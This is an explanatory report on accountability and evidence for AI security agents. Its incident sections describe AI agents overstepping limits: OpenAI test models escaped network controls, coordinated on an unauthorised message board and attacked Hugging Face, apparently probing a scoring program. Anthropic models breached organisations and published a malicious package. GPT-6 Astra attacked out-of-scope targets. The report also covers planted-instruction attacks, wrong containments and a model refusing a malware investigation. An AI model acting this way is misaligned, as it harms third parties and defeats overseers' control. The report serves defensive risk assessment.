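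APRA backs its letter with a warning of stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that fail to manage AI risks. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth notes that standards on operational risk and information security already bind these firms, and that Australia's Financial Accountability Regime makes individuals accountable. But Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) argue in *APRA's AI letter* that the expectations in the regulator's letter go well beyond the wording of those standards. Nandakumara told Help Net Security that APRA expects a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. In the letter, APRA asks for ownership and accountability, but the duty on individuals comes from the Financial Accountability Regime.

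Several EU laws are binding, but most apply only to certain organisations. The Digital Operational Resilience Act makes a financial firm's management ultimately responsible for its technology risk. The NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy and health, requires managers to approve and oversee security measures and allows them to be held liable for failures. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign competent people to oversee each system and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An agent that only defends computers will usually not count as high-risk, but one that also evaluates employees' behaviour may.

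The invented company is a shop, so the financial rules don't apply to it, and NIS2 probably doesn't either. The GDPR applies if the company has customers in the EU. It must then be able to show that it handled personal data lawfully, whatever its agents do, and that would be difficult without something like the cleanup record.

### The business owner or the security team

Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved the use of an agent should answer for the outcome. The security chief should answer for the guardrails, meaning what the agent can access, what it may do and how quickly someone can stop it. He thinks security teams often end up answering for business decisions only because nobody named anyone else. He would keep an agent out of production until somebody can name its owner.

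This division makes sense because the business leader gains from the agent's work and knows what an hour's interruption costs. A security team that had to answer for every mistake but got no credit for the time saved would be tempted to refuse even useful permissions. NIST's 2006 guide similarly has management approve some forensic actions, such as taking a critical system offline for six hours to copy its disk.

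However, a sales director can't easily judge whether a role is too broad or whether an agent could edit its own logs. If the director signs without understanding the risk, the company has recorded who is responsible without improving its controls. APRA wrote the detailed part of its letter to help the executives in charge of risk, technology and information security, so it evidently expects technical leaders to do more than give advice.

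Nandakumara's division between the business owner and the security team doesn't quite work for a security agent, because the security team fills both roles. At the invented company, the head of security wants the agent, grants its permission, runs the gateway that limits it and employs the incident lead who closes its cases. If the permission is too broad, everyone who could object works for the head of security.

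The company could have the director of online sales co-sign any permission that might let an agent interrupt the shop, since that department would bear the loss. It could also have internal auditors, who don't report to the head of security, check a sample of cleanup records. APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lack the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly when agents are involved, so the auditors may need training or outside help first.

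## What tests and incidents show about agents keeping to their limits

A company that has named someone to answer for an agent's mistakes still needs to estimate how many to expect. That requires evidence on whether agents judge attacks accurately enough to act alone and whether they stay within the limits people set. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. For instance, an agent misled by a planted log line can obey all eight rules and still miss the intruder, while a more skilled agent might identify every intruder but also break into a system nobody had asked it to touch.

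### Examining a compromised disk

In *SecRespond*, published in July 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a test that closely resembles the 03:00 investigation. They attacked ten of their own cloud servers and took a snapshot of each disk. They gave an agent the snapshot, along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and asked it to report what the intruder had done and write a plan for repairing the server. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts, so an agent that followed only the alerts would miss most of the attack.

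The researchers ran 23 models in the same agent software and graded their reports against 280 checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for planning repairs. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. No model both found every problem and planned a complete repair on any server.

The agents usually got the first repair right, such as stopping a malicious program, but often left out later ones, such as replacing leaked passwords or checking that the website still worked. They also missed many of the mechanisms that intruders install to survive a restart or a cleanup, scoring an average of 58.8% for finding them, though a conventional scanner scored only 2.1%. An analyst who relied on an agent's report might reconnect a server that the intruder could still enter.

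Giving GPT-5.4 a written routine based on an incident-response team's work raised its planning score on one server from 26% to 83%. The same routine lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 points on another server, probably because the model stopped looking once it had finished the listed steps.

Every time, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to investigate one of the servers, which was infected with a self-spreading malicious package, and its average excludes that server. A company should find out beforehand whether its agent will examine real malware, and have the agent's software wake the analyst if the agent refuses.

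Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested. Three AI models graded the reports, although their grades closely matched a human expert's on a sample. More importantly, the agents only wrote plans, so the scores don't show what would have happened if the agents had carried them out.

### Real attacks and false alarms

*SIR-Bench* (April 2026) measures whether an agent finds new evidence or only restates the alert, using 794 cases based on 129 real incident patterns. According to Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, the agent in the study recognised 97.1% of real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The study puts experienced analysts at roughly 85–90% and 70–80%, so the agent looks better at recognising attacks and about as good at dismissing false alarms. However, the researchers all work for one cloud provider and tested only their own agent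 on one type of log.

The threshold rule needs p, the chance that an alert is true, which depends on both these percentages and the share of alerts that are false to begin with. Roy and Singh cite research in which more than 70% of alerts were false or low-priority. If 700 of 1,000 alerts are false, the agent would confirm 291 of the 300 real attacks but also mistake 186 false alarms for attacks, so only 61% of the alerts it confirmed would be real. If 900 were false, the figure would be 29%. Both figures are far above the 1.5% threshold for isolating a laptop and far below the 95% threshold for shutting down a payment server.

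Agents seem to do worse when they have to find the attack themselves. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested models on threat hunting, or searching logs for signs of intruders. Vectra AI reports that the best of five models correctly flagged only 3.8% of the malicious activity on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious activity in each of 13 attack categories. The best model did so in five categories, and the other four models did so in none.

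MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 46% on the same benchmark, below the pass mark of 50%. Opus found three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash, at 100 times the cost. The averages of 3.8% and 46% are so far apart that they probably measure different things, and neither predicts how an agent would do in a particular company. Simbian, which Kumar runs, is a security vendor with an interest in showing that general-purpose models aren't enough by themselves.

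### Containing the wrong machine

Many benchmarks test what a model knows but not whether it can hold back. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from the security vendor SentinelOne, criticizes a Meta test for this. The test uses multiple-choice questions, whereas a real analyst has to decide when to stop and escalate.

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, tested how AI agents decide whether to contain an attack. In his simulation, an agent reads logs, alerts and emails, some of which contain planted instructions. It has 15 steps, and can isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset an account. Another AI model plays an attacker who starts with a deceptive email and tries to steal data. Barnes tested four models on 40 incidents each.

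| Model | Incidents where it contained something | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

When the models acted, they identified the real threat correctly, but they also contained unrelated machines, domains or accounts. They took about four wrong containment actions for every ten correct ones. They took roughly half of all containment actions without first looking up trusted evidence about the target. A gateway could enforce this lookup by refusing to isolate a machine until the agent has retrieved a trusted record about it.

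Crude planted instructions rarely worked. Instructions written to look like ordinary security work influenced the models' commands 15% to 25% of the time.

The exact rates won't carry over to a real company. With 40 incidents, GPT-5.2's true rate of incidents with a wrong containment could be from 68% to 91%. All four models are also old. Barnes's instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Every incident also seems to include a real attack, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would act when nothing was wrong. The results still give a company good reason not to let a model decide by itself which machine to isolate.

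### Results from the systems' own builders

The builders of three systems described earlier have published their own results. Vallabhaneni and colleagues say that SENTINEL-RL beats rival graph-based detectors on F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, but their own comparison lists 0.92 for the rival LMDetect and 0.89 for SENTINEL-RL. SENTINEL-RL leads on the share of correct alarms, although the rivals' figures come from their own papers and the test conditions may differ.

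Roy and Singh ran AgentSOC on a sample of 5,000 recorded login events, and it took about half a second to recommend a response. They measured its speed but not its accuracy, so they have little evidence for their claim that it makes triage more consistent.

Only Malik's network-repair system has results from live operation. He reports that it resolved over 90% of well-understood faults without a person and acted needlessly in under 5% of cases. None of those needless actions affected customers. He doesn't give the number of incidents. A security agent would probably do worse, because attackers can hide evidence and plant instructions, which doesn't happen with a broken router. At a company with 40 cases a month, a 5% rate would mean two needless actions a month.

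Many security teams are still cautious. Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection software, describes a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that another vendor commissioned. Among teams already using AI in their SOC, 57% have a person review every verdict. On a separate question, 30% said they let AI take low-risk actions automatically, and another 13% said they also allow medium-risk ones. Only 30% said the AI agreed with experienced analysts at least nine times in ten.

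The survey also gives a reason to use imperfect agents. The average organisation never investigates about 28% of its alerts, so even a mediocre investigation of those alerts by an agent could help. This supports letting agents read logs and copy disks more than letting them disconnect servers.

### The Hugging Face incident

Most evidence on whether agents stay within scope comes from tests of hacking ability. In July 2026, OpenAI was running such tests on several models with reduced safeguards, using controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models got past those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, then the systems of Hugging Face, a company where developers share AI models and data. An unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible.

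Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack on Hugging Face over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. The attack grew out of their assigned task, though nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

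CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

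The monitoring therefore worked, but people made the wrong decision about what it found. At the invented company, an alert that the agent is using an unapproved channel should stop the agent automatically. Staff would then decide whether to restart it, which is safer than deciding at night whether to interrupt it.

OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is the developer's own judgement after the event. Detection would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, which didn't happen in June.

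### Finding and repairing the damage

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement the next day. It later said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping it check what the models had done in its own network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. Hugging Face also used outside forensic specialists, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

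Axios reports that, besides Hugging Face, the agents had reached a user's account on another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Dubach writes that OpenAI acknowledged limited use of four accounts on outside services.

To clean up each of these accounts, someone has to change the password, end any open sessions and check what the agents did with the access. OpenAI can't do all of that itself, because the accounts belong to other people. The cleanup procedure for the 03:00 case wouldn't have found these accounts, because it searches by case number and an agent that has got around the gateway doesn't leave one. To find everything an escaped agent touched, investigators have to reconstruct its path from logs, as they would for any other intruder.

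Besides fixing individual flaws, OpenAI plans tighter network and access controls, stronger confinement of running programs and regular automated security tests, according to its technical report. The company is also expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, changing how it trains models and centralising its incident response. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some information.

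### Anthropic's three breaches and a British test

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

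The word "misconfigured" suggests that the models could reach real systems that the testers thought they couldn't. If so, the models may not have had to defeat any barrier. The package also shows how far a temporary resource can spread. Removing it from the library stops new downloads but doesn't clean the machines that have already run it. Somebody has to identify the owners of those machines, warn them and replace any passwords the package could have read.

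The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured how often models go out of scope. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes the results, which the institute reported on 28 September. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, and the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block hacking.

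Astra's rate was more than four times as high, but it may not have been more willing to ignore its scope. The test counted completed attacks, so a weaker model that tried to leave its scope and failed would look better behaved than it was. A good record may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill, and could get worse when a company upgrades to a more capable model.

### What carries over to a security agent

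In all of these cases, people had asked the models to hack something, mostly with some safeguards removed. The invented company's agent investigates an alert, uses a commercial model with its normal safeguards, and has no scoring program to exploit, so 29.2% is not an estimate of the chance that such an agent will attack another company. OpenAI's tests also involved far more agents than one company would run at night, and those agents could share what they learned.

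The gap between stated and enforced scope carries over to other agents because it doesn't depend on the agent's job. OpenAI and Anthropic both set boundaries for their tests, and both found that the systems around the models allowed more than the testers intended. A security team with one analyst on call is unlikely to configure its forensic account more carefully than companies that build and study these models.

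Flaws in ordinary software can also let an agent exceed its limits. Vectra AI describes one, published in August 2026, in a product that manages endpoint sensors. Anyone with permission to write and test detection rules could also trigger response actions on the machines without the permission those actions normally required. The vendor fixed the flaw, and there is no record of anyone exploiting it. If a company had let an agent write detection rules but not isolate machines, the flaw could have let the agent isolate them anyway.

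A security agent has some of the same opportunities as the agents in the tests. It reads attack tools and stolen passwords on suspect disks, and it has credentials that work on several systems. If it runs beside other agents, they could use a shared store of case notes as an unofficial message board. The company can reduce these risks by testing the boundary directly. For example, an engineer could use the agent's account to try to reach the internet from the forensic network. If the connection succeeds, the written policy is wrong about what the agent can do, however the agent behaves.

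Vectra AI reports that engineers at a large online platform told the Black Hat security conference in August that they had "abandoned unconstrained agent autonomy" in favour of a more tightly structured design. They were describing their own experience, not a controlled comparison, but their system was in real use detecting and hunting attackers.

### What nobody has measured

No one seems to have published a count of how often agents built on language models isolate healthy machines in live use. Barnes's rates come from a simulation, Malik's come from network faults, and the 99% confidence level Microsoft cites for automatic attack disruption applies to a system with a fixed set of responses. Without such a count, a company can't put a reliable value for p into the threshold rule.

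There is even less evidence on cleanup. None of these benchmarks has an agent create machines, copies and credentials and then checks whether it removed them. The closest measure is SecRespond's score for the quality of response plans, which covers steps such as checking that repairs worked. Models averaged only 31.8% on it. An agent that doesn't plan to check its repairs to a server may also fail to check that it has deleted its own disk copies.

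Nobody seems to have published how often defensive agents go outside their scope during ordinary work. Records of the requests a gateway refused would be a useful start, but companies have little reason to publish them. According to Vectra AI, no benchmark yet compares commercial products.

A company can gather some evidence itself by letting the agent propose containment for several months while people make the decisions, then comparing each proposal with what the investigation found. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of proposals are wrong, it needs about 300 correct proposals in a row. At 40 cases a month, with one proposal each, that takes seven and a half months, and the vendor may well replace the model before then.
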